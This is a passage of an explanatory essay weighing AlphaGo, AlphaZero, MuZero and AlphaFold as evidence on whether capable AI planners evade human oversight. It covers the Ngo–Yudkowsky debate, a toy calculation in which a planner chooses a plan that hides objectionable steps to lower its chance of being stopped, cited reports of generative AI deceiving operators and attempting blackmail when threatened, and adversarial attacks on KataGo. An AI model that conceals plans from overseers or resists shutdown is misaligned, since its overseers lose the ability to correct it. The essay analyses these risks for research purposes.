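# AlphaGo, AlphaFold and theorem provers as evidence on whether powerful AI evades human oversight

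## The argument that capable planners resist oversight, and what would count against it

AlphaGo, AlphaFold and automated theorem provers are narrow AI systems, which means that the training, inputs and outputs of each belong to one kind of task. Each does its task at or beyond the level of human experts. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Theorem provers look for formal proofs, which a separate program can check line by line. All of these systems optimise hard, and none is known to have worked against the people who run it.

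That record bears on a dispute about more powerful AI. Oversight means people's ability to observe, correct, retrain or shut down an AI system. Some theorists argue that an AI able to find strong plans will by default also find plans that get around oversight, a view referred to here as the coupling claim. If it is true, anyone who builds a very capable planner will also have to contend with its resistance to being shut down. Whether AlphaGo and AlphaFold are the counterexamples they appear to be depends on which version of the claim is meant, and its defenders and critics have often meant different versions.

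### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held one of the longest debates about this argument, over two sessions on a chat server. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the default outcome of present AI development. Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to call anything in the transcript his "main" argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular doubts and would have told someone else something different. So this is one of several arguments for his conclusion.

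Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups would have AI capable of destroying the world, after which too many would have it. Somebody would have to use that period to stop the rest. He calls an act large enough to do this a pivotal act, and his stock example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU (the chips that AI runs on) and do nothing else. He used the example to show the scale required, not to propose doing it. As far as he could tell, no group of people could do anything that big unaided, so an AI would have to do the difficult part, and an AI that is safe because it is weak could not.

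Ngo wondered whether an AI might come to understand the world far better than people do but be much less "agentic", meaning it would have few of the mechanisms people use to pursue goals. Training it to predict or to answer questions would do little to develop them.

Yudkowsky answered with a description of what problem-solving is: a search for inputs that a model of results maps to high scores. He gave no formula, but one is easy to write down. Let A be the set of things the system could output, such as moves, designs, proofs or plans. For each a in A, the world model M (whatever the system uses to predict the results of its actions) gives a predicted result M(a), and the objective U gives that result a score. The search returns

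the a in A for which U(M(a)) is highest,

or as near to it as time allows. A chess engine fits this description, and so, loosely, does a cat after a mouse. The outward sign of such a search, for Yudkowsky, is that the outcome stays put while the circumstances vary. Drop a person in one place and they find food; drop them somewhere else and they find food again. He allowed that the searching need not go on in the animal's head at the time. A cat may only be replaying stored reactions, but earlier failures to catch mice adjusted those reactions, and evolution shaped the brain that stores them. Something similar holds for a neural network. Training is a search over the network's internal settings, and it can leave behind a system that itself searches, or one that just reacts well.

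### Why an overseer counts as an obstacle

The argument extends to human oversight through instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals make the same means useful. An agent can better achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on, holds resources and keeps that goal unchanged. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to developers, who want to add safeguards, revise a model's goals, and replace or shut down a model that worries them. On this account, an AI whose goal differs from theirs achieves more of it if they fail to do these things, and it can get around a guardrail with the same kind of thinking it uses to get around a technical obstacle.

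A toy example with invented numbers shows how planning can lead a system to evade oversight. Suppose a system is choosing between two plans, and a plan scores nothing if people stop it halfway. The open plan would score 100, but people have a 20 per cent chance of stopping it, so its expected score is 80. The discreet plan hides the part they would object to. It would score only 90, but the chance of a stop falls to 5 per cent, so its expected score is 85.5. The system therefore chooses the discreet plan. It needn't dislike its overseers to do this, and nobody wrote concealment or survival into its objective. If its world model left out the overseers, it would ignore the chance of a stop and choose the open plan, because 100 is more than 90. Much of the argument about AlphaGo depends on whether a system's world model includes its overseers.

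Yudkowsky has tried for years to persuade people that the danger lies in the calculations and not in the machine's psychology. In an unpublished story of his, a time loop with no mind has to be consistent with itself, and it ends up killing the people who built the time machine, because otherwise they would not have let it run. Ngo suggested an AI that merely writes plans for people to carry out, but this did little to reassure Yudkowsky, because a plan that works has to overcome obstacles, whoever carries it out. Ngo then asked about training an AI so that it spends 99 per cent of its time on the actual problem and 1 per cent on manipulating whoever will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designs nanomachines, 1 per cent spent on how to kill the operators is lethal.

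Soares compared a plan that brings about one particular future from many starting points to a laser that has to keep refocusing to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. Yudkowsky liked the comparison. In this analogy, shutting the AI down or changing its goal is another disturbance, so developers are asking for an AI that compensates for every disturbance except the ones they cause. MIRI calls an AI that accepts correction in this way "corrigible", and according to *If Anyone Builds It*, researchers have had trouble even defining the property in simple models.

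The objective in the toy calculation gives no credit for candour. One that heavily penalised concealment would reverse the choice, even with an equally strong search. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, made roughly this objection when discussing the debate with Yudkowsky that November. Shah argued that reasoning about consequences is frightening only to the extent that it aims at something bad, and thought there was a fair chance that it would aim at something good enough without much special effort. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that hard optimisation for one thing produces a system that cares about things correlated with it in training. On that view, a system trained to be candid may end up with an aim that resembles candour only in familiar situations. The formula can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't specify where U comes from.

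### Red cars and blue cars

The formula also leaves open whether training will produce a planner whose skills extend to dealing with its overseers. An AI company that wants a system to do chemistry might get one that can do only chemistry. Yudkowsky responds to this hope by comparing it to trying to build a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Colour makes no difference to driving, so whatever patterns training finds for red cars will also work on blue cars. The system could be taught to refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving them out of the training will not make it unable to drive them.

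The comparison rests on Yudkowsky's claim that training tends to find general patterns before narrow tricks. A hard problem breaks up into many subproblems, and he thinks patterns that cover all of them are easier to find than a separate trick for each, and that such patterns carry over to problems nobody trained for. His evidence comes mostly from human evolution. Natural selection rewarded people's ancestors for skills such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains went on to build nuclear reactors. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which generalised across subjects far more than the economist Robin Hanson had expected when he and Yudkowsky argued about AI in 2008.

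Ngo thought GPT-3 was evidence for both sides, since it could do a fair amount of reasoning but showed hardly any drive towards goals. He argued that humans have both because they evolved in bodies that had to survive all day, among rivals, and each generation had to relearn nearly everything from scratch. A network trained on mathematics or science has no such history. He added that people who do not know how two abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

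This last concession seems to me the important one for any reader who wants to rest the argument on the comparison. The answer is obvious for red and blue cars because everybody already knows that paint doesn't affect steering. The two men disagreed about whether playing Go differs from deceiving an operator as driving a red car differs from driving a blue one, or as driving differs from swimming.

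### The counterexample in its popular form

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, offered a counterexample in the *New York Times*. In a passage that has circulated under the heading *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he cited studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or tried blackmail when something threatened its continued operation. He wrote that AlphaFold and the driving systems in Waymo's robotaxis will not misbehave that way "because their operating parameters are much narrower". He recommended using specialised systems more and general ones less, a position close to that of advocates of tool AI, meaning AI that people use for set tasks, without general autonomy.

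It is hard to dispute that AlphaFold is narrow, but "narrower" needs unpacking as an explanation of safety, because AlphaFold and Waymo's cars are narrow in different ways. AlphaFold takes in a sequence and gives back a shape. A Waymo car's outputs are also limited, mainly to steering and braking, but it drives on open city streets and has to predict what pedestrians, passengers and police officers will do next, including when they are about to step in front of it. If both systems are safe, "narrower" has to cover at least two separate reasons, and someone who wants to know whether a more powerful system would be safe needs to know which reason accounts for the safety.

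Defenders of the coupling claim knew about the counterexample well before Marcus wrote. In notes on the 2021 debate, Soares guessed that Ngo saw the progress from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold as evidence that people could save the world without "lasers", meaning AI that corrects its plans to counter every disturbance.

### Three readings of the coupling claim

What AlphaGo refutes, if it refutes anything, depends on which of three statements is on the table.

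1. The universal reading: all strong optimisation evades oversight, whatever the optimisation is about.
2. The world-model reading: strong optimisation over a world model that contains the overseers evades oversight by default.
3. The task reading: tasks that would transform the world need strong optimisation over a world model that contains the overseers.

The task reading is alarming only when combined with the world-model reading. Together they imply that any AI capable of something on the scale of a pivotal act will, by default, also work around the people in charge of it. Someone can accept either reading and reject the other.

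Defenders of the universal reading are surprisingly hard to find. The LessWrong post *Chess bots do not have goals* attributes to Yudkowsky "and many others" the belief that even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation, but its writer was not sure of any evidence for the belief. A commenter doubted that anyone holds this view about real chess programs, and guessed that anyone who claimed to would be stretching "chess bot" to cover something like ChatGPT.

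Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo in 2021 very nearly rule out the universal reading of MIRI's position. Ngo said that people could already build systems that beat humans at quite a few tasks without any search general enough to even attempt a takeover, and Yudkowsky agreed without reservation. He thought it possible that a shallow system could prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach. He also told Ngo that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out", and that with good enough methods one could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. He is pessimistic because he expects that nobody will have such methods in time. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is weaker evidence against the universal reading. It would halt dangerous advances while keeping "current, safe AI applications" available, but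 someone could believe that today's narrow programs are safe and that much stronger ones would not be.

He and Soares defend the world-model reading. *If Anyone Builds It* ties the conflict between intelligence and correction to "powerful domain-general intelligence", which excludes chess programs, and the page's title includes the word "usually". MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, describes problem-solving over a long time horizon as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. In philosophy, the review *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) presents a more detached version of the argument, in which, "under certain assumptions", advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. Shah disputes the default, for the reason above. Ngo disputes it for systems not far above human level, where he expects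 training to strongly influence what an AI spends its effort on.

The camps divide differently on the task reading. Shah told Yudkowsky that he agreed, even "violently", that plans with very high impact require reasoning about consequences. He differed over how much useful work people could get before that reasoning became deep enough to be deadly, and he expected shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, without a sudden change of kind. Ngo thinks that AI could make breakthroughs in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue what its developers intend) before it becomes strongly superhuman at seeking power. Yudkowsky rejected this view, telling Shah that asking for safely weak systems that do world-saving work is nearly always asking for "nonwet water". Ngo disliked Shah's label "narrow AI" because Ngo meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including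 some quite general ones that only answer questions. AlphaFold's success therefore does not automatically support Ngo's view.

### What a Go program could show

A program that plays Go far better than any person, and has never done anything but play Go, is evidence against the universal reading. If that reading were true, such strong optimisation should have led the program to try to influence the people running it. More search should make such attempts more likely, which its operators can test by letting it search for longer. A defender could always reply that the optimisation was not yet strong enough, but unless they state how strong is enough, no program could ever count against the universal reading.

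The same program does not test the world-model reading, because its world model contains only a board and the rules for changing it. With no overseer in the model, no plan can score better by evading one, just as when the overseers dropped out of the toy calculation. Good behaviour is about equally probable whether the reading is true or false, so it provides almost no evidence either way. Yudkowsky made a version of this point, with some scorn, in a comment he added in November 2021. He imagined researchers who train a system that can learn only from situations it has already met, leave shutdowns out of its training, and then announce that it has not learned to avoid shutdown.

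A case would count against the world-model reading only if a strong planner could represent the people able to stop it, stood to score higher by evading them, and left them alone even though nobody had made a special effort to ensure that it did. The last condition is especially hard to meet, because developers who deploy a strong planner among people will normally have made some effort of this kind.

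On the task reading, no Go program or similar system will transform the world, however well it performs its task or however much it is enlarged. It would count against this reading if a system with no overseers in its world model carried out, or made possible, something on the scale of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky said that if designing protein factories that build nanomachines posed no challenge different in kind from predicting how proteins fold, people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3 (hypothetical in 2021), which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not think the condition held. Smaller successes by narrow systems should also count somewhat against the reading when they are surprising, even if none of them refutes it. Soares admitted he was surprised by how far shallow pattern-learning had gone, GPT in particular, but he still predicted that it would not go far enough.

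Ngo made a more general complaint, that the idea behind this argument had made few predictions in advance. He wanted such predictions to help distinguish a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong thing to ask for. Probability theory never led to a discovery like the new planet astronomers found using Newton's theory of gravity, he argued, yet people are right to rely on it. That is fair about probability theory, but the coupling claim, unlike probability theory, forecasts how the first very capable AIs will behave, so some cases must be able to count against it.

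### Five questions for any case

Five facts about a system decide which of the readings it can test.

1. What does it search? The candidates may be moves, protein shapes, proof steps or plans, and training is a search as well. In a closed domain such as Go, known rules fix every possible state and action. A rich domain is too large to search fully, and people cannot rule out routes to the goal that they never foresaw.
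2. What does it score? The winner of a game is a matter of rule. If the score comes from a person's approval, then influencing the person is one way to raise it.
3. Can overseers appear in the world model? A system that has no means of representing an operator or an off switch cannot plan around either, though training may still reward behaviour that happens to get past them.
4. What can its outputs affect? A stone on a board, a file of atomic coordinates and a car in traffic are very different channels into the world. Yudkowsky would add that a person who reads the output and acts on it is a channel too.
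5. Who or what checks the outputs? Some tasks have a checker, a program or procedure that decides whether an output is correct without having to produce it. For others there is only human judgement, which may not be up to the job. Yudkowsky's illustration for Shah was an AI that hands over megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators to lay trillions of atoms in place, where no human could work out what all the instructions were for.

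## AlphaGo and its successors

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. The rules fit on a page, but a typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that examines very few of these continuations. It uses one neural network to pick out promising moves, another to evaluate the positions they lead to, and a search that combines the two.

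### How AlphaGo chooses a move

The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a board position, and the value network estimates which player will win from that position. Together they make the search manageable, because AlphaGo spends little time on moves to which the policy network gives a low probability and can roughly estimate how good a line of play is without following it to the end of the game.

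DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of that network then played against its own earlier versions, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. The value network learned to predict winners from games played by the improved copy. The search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated people, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas the improved network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

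AlphaGo chooses a move by building a tree. The root is the current position, and each branch is a legal move leading to another position. The program repeats four steps until it runs out of time.

1. It starts at the root and goes down the tree, taking at each position the move with the highest selection score, until it reaches a position with no branches yet.
2. The policy network gives a probability to each legal move from there, and these moves become new branches.
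3. The program evaluates the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast, crude game played out to the end. Later versions use the network's estimate alone.
4. It adds the evaluation to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each of their visit counts.

When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often from the root. The selection score, in the form DeepMind used from 2017, is

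Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here s is a position and a is a move. Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, and can be read as an estimated chance of winning. P(s,a) is the move's probability from the policy network, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had few visits.

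Suppose c is 1 and N(s) is 100. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.3 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/61, or about 0.60. Move B looks slightly worse, with a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.2, but it has only 5 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/6, or about 0.83. The search therefore explores B next. If B's average stays at 0.50, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after about fifteen more visits A has the higher score again. If B turns out to be better than it looked, its average rises and the search keeps visiting it. If time had run out at the start of this example, AlphaGo would have played A, because A had the most visits, 60 of the 100.

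The players alternate in the search tree as they do on the board. At the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, with the same networks, so in effect it models the opponent as a copy of itself.

### Learning from self-play

In 2017 DeepMind did away with the human games. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described, starts from a single network with random settings that does both jobs. It plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations for each move. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, its choices can serve as lessons for the network. Training adjusts the network to reduce

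(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large settings. The first term compares the result of the game, z, with the result the network predicted, v. The second compares the share of visits that the search gave each move, π, with the network's own first guesses, p. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better lessons.

After training, AlphaGo Zero still depends heavily on searching ahead through possible moves. Its network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale used in Go and chess, and with search it rated 5,185. A lead of 200 points on that scale means winning about 75 per cent of games.

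In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called the result AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate player for each game. DeepMind later used a similar search in its theorem prover, AlphaProof.

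AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before, and the feat had seemed at least ten years off. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and in January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero played other programs. After three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and after forty days a larger version beat Master 89–11. DeepMind (2017) called AlphaGo Zero arguably the strongest Go player in history.

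In chess, AlphaZero lost none of its first 100 games against Stockfish, a champion conventional program, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which the program won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero at Go.

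### What the search tree leaves out

AlphaGo and AlphaZero search over legal moves. In Go the network has 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The score is the result of the game. The world model is an exact simulator, a program that uses the rules of Go to compute the board after any move. The search tree contains only Go moves and the positions they lead to, so no branch includes an operator or a power switch.

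AlphaGo Zero's training included interventions of roughly the kind that the coupling claim is about. To save computing time, the training procedure resigned games that looked lost, and it set the threshold to keep the share that the program could have won by playing on below 5 per cent. So an outside rule sometimes stopped the program short of a win. A planner that represented this rule might have gained by keeping its estimates above the threshold. But the simulated games in the search tree ended only when both players passed or after 722 moves, so no line of play could score better by avoiding resignation. The tree also did not represent the rule that replaced the reigning player whenever a newer one won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

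AlphaGo's output is a single move, although it also influences people who study its games. Lee called its 37th move in their second game creative, and players of all levels have since analysed it. The search picked that move only for its effect on the game, not for its effect on people. The rules determine who won even when nobody can tell whether a particular move was good. DeepMind says move 37 overturned hundreds of years of thinking about Go, which suggests that an expert would have found it hard to approve or veto the move on the spot.

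One agent in the tree can thwart the program, and that is the opponent. The program does route around the opponent. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's chess as maximising the mobility of its own pieces while minimising the mobility of the other side's. It also learned to protect its king. Nobody wrote mobility or king safety into the objective. They emerged because a hemmed-in opponent has fewer ways to interfere, which is instrumental convergence on a chessboard. (AlphaZero did not hoard resources, however. It readily gave up pieces early in a game for an advantage much later.)

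This gives the coupling claim some support, because it shows a planner working around an agent in its world model. The support is limited because chess is zero-sum, so restricting the opponent is the task itself. An overseer usually wants most of what the system is meant to achieve, and conflicts with it only over certain plans. A chess match cannot show how often such conflicts would arise.

### MuZero's learned model

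Exact simulators are rare outside games, and nobody has one for a factory or a household. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) therefore introduces MuZero, a program that searches without an exact simulator.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves at every point in the tree, and to recognise when an imagined game has ended. MuZero replaces all of this with a learned model. One part of the model turns the program's observations, such as a Go board or the screen of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts good moves and the likely outcome from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from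 a board. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five real steps. The hidden state only has to lead to good predictions, so it need not look like a board.

MuZero still needs the real game. It learns from the moves, rewards and results of games played there. Before each real move, it also gets a list of legal moves from the game, although deeper in the search tree it has to rely on what it has learned. It can look ahead without a simulator, but it still needs a place to practise where mistakes do no harm and the score is always right. In DeepMind's tests on 57 Atari video games, the main version learned from 20 billion frames of play. Training such a system to run a power station would require somewhere it could safely make millions of mistakes.

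With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its play kept improving as search time increased to ten seconds per move, although in training it had searched for only about a tenth of a second per move. In the Atari games, the gains from extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

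Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined this by training MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go on a small board, the pictures stayed close to the real positions for the first few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong became unclear sooner. Planning made up for many of these errors, but very large search trees could make play worse. The coupling claim is about plans that reach far ahead in a complicated world, where this kind of model was weakest.

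AlphaZero's world model can represent only what is in the rules of the game, but MuZero's learned model may come to represent anything in its observations that helps predict the reward. If those observations had included a human overseer whose interventions changed the score, training would have favoured hidden states that tracked the overseer. MuZero observed only boards and game screens, so it had no overseer to learn about. It might have had one if it had played chess through a camera in a physical room.

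### How weak players beat KataGo

Superhuman Go programs have weaknesses that their ratings do not show. Lee's single win against AlphaGo was an early hint of this. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) pointed out that human players thought AlphaGo's games were even until it won. He later added a note that AlphaGo's defeat in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post.

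The weaknesses turned out to be much larger than that game suggested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained their attackers in a similar way, except that each attacker played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies during tree search. The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

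The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search but was still about as strong as a leading European player. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for the areas where those stones remained. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo.

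The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another attacker. The new attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the entire ring before KataGo responds. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of the time. Yet the attackers play Go so badly that amateurs can beat them. Human experts have learned the ring trick and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

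Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the fault.

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but further training of that attacker brought its win rate from 0 back up to 92 per cent, for 8 per cent of the computing that the defence had used. A quite different attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, won 91 per cent of games against a superhuman setting.
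- The researchers put a KataGo network through nine rounds of training against successive attackers. A new attacker then won 81 per cent of games, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, though its success fell when the defender searched more deeply.
- They also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was to blame. Ring attacks beat that one too.

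With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never encounter the unusual positions it misjudges. The programs' search method may also explain why more search helps so little. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this tends to cancel out the network's errors. The errors will not cancel out, however, if the network misjudges rings in the same way throughout the search tree.

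A high rating measures how well a program does against its usual opponents, and its worst case can be far below that. This is encouraging for oversight, because people can sometimes beat a system that is much better than they are at its task. But the attackers needed a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on over a great many games, and people trying to stop a misbehaving AI may have no such copy and only one attempt. The results are also a discouraging sign for efforts to train bad behaviour out of a system one example at a time, because the repairs to KataGo held against the attacks used in its training but failed against new ones.

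### Do game programs have goals?

*Chess bots do not have goals* disputes the common description of AlphaZero as trying to win. It argues that a trained chess program gets no reward for winning or feedback for losing, and cannot tell that successive boards belong to the same game. The program doesn't set traps for weaker players, protest when the opponent makes an illegal move, or look for more games to win.

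A finished program gets no further reward, but its search still ranks moves by their predicted results, so it has an objective whenever it plays. The remark about successive boards does not fit AlphaZero, whose input includes the last eight positions and, in chess, a count of the moves so far. Because AlphaZero's search tree models an opponent as good as itself, it does not set traps for weaker players. The attacking programs that beat KataGo do set traps. They use much the same algorithm, but their world model contains a particular, fallible opponent. Their designers trained them to beat that opponent, so the traps are not an unwanted side effect, but they do show how readily this kind of search exploits the flaws of an agent it can predict.

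The point about illegal moves and further games is correct and explains most of the disagreement. If having a goal means pursuing it by any available means, AlphaZero has none, because it would do nothing about an opponent who swept the pieces off the board. But it does have a goal within the legal positions of chess if reaching the same outcome from varied circumstances is enough, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of search. Both descriptions lead to the same forecasts about chess programs and differ only in what they imply about systems with a wider domain.

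One commenter replied to the post on those grounds, writing that MIRI argues a superintelligence will be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among valid chess moves, not that Stockfish will become a superintelligence. The post's writer answered that no training environment is as complex as the real world, so every AI trains in a narrow domain to some extent, and reasonably asked for a better example of a goal-oriented AI in a complex domain. Stockfish shows what relentless search looks like in a domain that somebody has fixed, but it provides no evidence about whether training would produce such search in a domain that nobody can specify.

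### Good behaviour that both sides expected

Stephen Omohundro, who wrote a paper on the drives that AI systems will have, seems to have expected trouble even from chess programs. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, says the paper treats existing kinds of AI as goal-seeking systems. If such a system's goal is to win at chess, it threatens anything in the way of winning, including people. If that summary is fair, AlphaZero is a clear counterexample.

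How much a clean record should change someone's mind about the universal reading depends on how likely they thought trouble would be if that reading were true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person gave the universal reading a 10 per cent chance of being true, and thought that if it were, there was an even chance that some game program would have acted against its operators by now. The clean record then lowers the 10 per cent to about 5. Someone who thought trouble almost certain under the universal reading should now consider that reading very unlikely.

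AlphaGo's good behaviour neither strengthens nor weakens the world-model reading. The condition about world models follows directly from Yudkowsky's description of search, so anyone could have worked it out before AlphaGo existed. It may look like something the reading's defenders added later to save the theory, because Yudkowsky's concession to Ngo about superhuman but harmless systems came in 2021, five years after the match with Lee. AlphaGo's behaviour doesn't support Marcus's explanation either, because it fits Yudkowsky's view equally well.

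The two sides do disagree about how far learned skills generalise, which Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars was about, and the Go programs provide some evidence on this. In the nine rounds of training against ring attacks, the attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well. The network learned to beat the versions it had met but kept losing to new ones. Although it was superhuman at Go and saw thousands of examples in which the game depended on a ring that could be captured, it did not learn the general idea, which amateurs learn easily.

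A defender of the comparison could answer that KataGo's network was trained only on Go, and that models trained on more varied material generalise much better, as Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3 did. This may well be right, but it would mean that general skill comes from broad training and not from strong optimisation alone. Narrow training would then protect people in addition to the protection they get from a program that can only output moves.

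## AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape in a laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. The paper presents AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shape of a medium-sized protein in about a minute on one chip, once it has the related sequences it needs.

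AlphaGo could compute the result of any move from the rules of Go. Protein folding follows the laws of physics, but simulating it takes too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins, and the available models of the forces are too inaccurate. AlphaFold 2 instead learned from proteins whose structures were already known.

### From a sequence to a shape

The program starts by searching databases for related proteins. It lines up their sequences in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. As couteiral explains in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein have to evolve together, because a change in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too. Columns that vary together therefore suggest which parts of the chain are in contact. Accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about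 30 related sequences.

48 network blocks refine this table together with a grid that has an entry for every pair of positions. They push the grid towards describing a structure that could exist in space. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two pairs in such triangles.

The last part of the network turns the grid into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly shifts and rotates them. The chain between the pieces may break along the way, which lets the network correct every part of the protein at once. Then the whole network runs again with its output as an extra input. Jumper and colleagues traced four such passes. For an easy protein, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks, while a difficult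 one from the coronavirus changed several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

AlphaFold outputs a position for every atom except hydrogen, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score is the network's own prediction of how well its structure would agree with an experiment.

DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, had released by April 2018. The main part of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

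the average over all k and i of min( ‖T_k⁻¹(x_i) − T*_k⁻¹(x*_i)‖ , d ).

Here x_i is the predicted position of atom i, T_k is the predicted position and orientation of amino acid k, the stars mark the true values, and d is a cap. The formula measures how far atom i appears, from the viewpoint of amino acid k, from where it appears in the true structure, and averages this over every atom and every viewpoint. Rotating the whole protein changes nothing, but a mirror image scores badly even though all the distances between its atoms are right. The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average.

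Smaller terms in the loss function train the confidence score and penalise impossible bonds. DeepMind then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures and kept the high-confidence ones. It trained a new network from scratch on a mix of three predicted structures for every experimental one.

AlphaFold 2 was publicly tested in 2020 at CASP14, part of a biennial blind assessment in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have found, or will soon find, but have not published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes how Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, reacted before he knew whose entries they were: either the group was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated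 somehow". Cheating would have been difficult because the structures were unpublished.

### Structure prediction in 2026

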